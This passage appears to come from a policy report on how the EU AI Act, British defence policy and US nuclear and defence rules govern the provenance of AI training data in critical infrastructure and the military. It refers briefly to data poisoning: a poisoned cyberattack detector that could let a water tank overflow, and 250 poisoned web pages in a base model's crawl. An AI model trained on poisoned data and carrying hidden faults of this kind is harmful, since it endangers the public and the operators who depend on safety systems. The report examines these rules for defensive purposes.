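AI in infrastructure is high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example, so an alarm on a water company's pump could well qualify. The preamble excludes components used only for cyber-security, so a cyberattack detector like the one in the water-tank experiment might not be subject to these duties, even though poisoning it could let a tank overflow.

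The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for infrastructure uses like these. Until then, a European water company has to get any evidence about training data through its own contracts.

It is unclear how far Article 10 applies to the training data of a commercial base model. A company that builds a pressure monitor on someone else's model can document its own fine-tuning data but has rarely seen the data used to train the base model. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary might show that the training data included a large web crawl, but not whether the crawl contained a specific set of 250 poisoned pages.

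The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sells a product to civilian customers, the Act still applies to those sales, so the company would have training-data records that an army could ask to see. The Act doesn't require such records from a company that builds a target recogniser only for an army.

### British defence policy and American nuclear rules

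Armed forces can fill part of that gap with their own policies. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It directs the ministry's staff and is not a statute, so it affects a supplier only through its contract with the ministry. The ministry can demand full records from a company that builds a sonar classifier for the Royal Navy. It has much less power over a language-model developer with millions of other customers, which can refuse to disclose its pretraining data and lose only one sale.

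The American nuclear rules are stricter about provenance but cover different things. Appendix B, the quality regulation discussed earlier, makes a reactor's licensee responsible for tracing safety-related parts, regardless of what the supplier prefers. Regulators wrote it in 1970 for materials, parts and components, and it doesn't mention training data. A licensee who wanted to put a trained model into a safety system would still have to satisfy it, which may be enough to discourage the attempt. It normally wouldn't cover an office chatbot at the same plant.

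### The same model sold to three customers

Suppose a company trains an image model partly on scraped pictures and sells versions of it to a European water company, an American water company and a European air force. From December 2027, the AI Act requires records of the data's origin for the European water company's version if the model is a safety component. The American water company can consult the joint data-security guidance and the agencies' advice on operational technology, but both are voluntary, so neither obliges the supplier to give it anything. The air force's version may help choose a pilot's targets, but the AI Act requires no records for it if the company makes it solely for military use.

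Section 1513 covers the development data of systems that the Pentagon buys, so an American air force would have stronger formal protection. How much stronger depends on the framework and the contract rules. The same applies to general language models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

The executive branch could close some of these gaps without a new law. According to Mondaq, the White House's national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered that DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. It also required the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for the government's most sensitive networks, to issue policy on governing AI. Any of these documents could set binding rules on the provenance of training data.
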